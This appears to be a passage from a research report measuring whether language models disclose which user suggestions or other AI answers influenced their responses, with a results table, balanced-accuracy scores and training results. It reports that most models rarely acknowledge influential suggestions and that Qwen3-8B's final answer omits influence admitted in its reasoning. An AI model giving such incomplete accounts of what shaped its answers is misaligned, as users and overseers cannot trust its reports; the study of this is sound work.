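|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% |

Balanced accuracy averages how often a model reports a suggestion that changed its answer and how often it reports nothing when the suggestion made no difference. Guessing gives 0.50, and the eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Most of the models rarely reported that a suggestion had changed their answer, while GPT-5 mini named the suggestion nearly as often when it had made no difference as when it had changed the answer.

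Training can improve this. The researchers trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on the models' own responses, after correcting only the line that named the sources. Balanced accuracy on user suggestions ranged from 0.49 to 0.80 before training and from 0.85 to 0.90 afterward.

A model's final answer may leave out what the model wrote in its reasoning. When researchers trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning, the balanced accuracy of its acknowledgements was 0.74 in the reasoning but only 0.50 in the final answer, which is the part a user sees.

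The trained models had more trouble when a prompt contained two pieces of information that pointed to different answers. The three models in this test scored 0.75–0.79, up from 0.61–0.67. The two Qwen models named another AI's answer in only 8–9% of the cases where it had influenced them. The models' statements about what influenced them also cover whole pieces of information, so they don't show which sentence or word in a passage mattered. But they take only a single run, while measuring influence by removal takes several further runs for every piece in the prompt.
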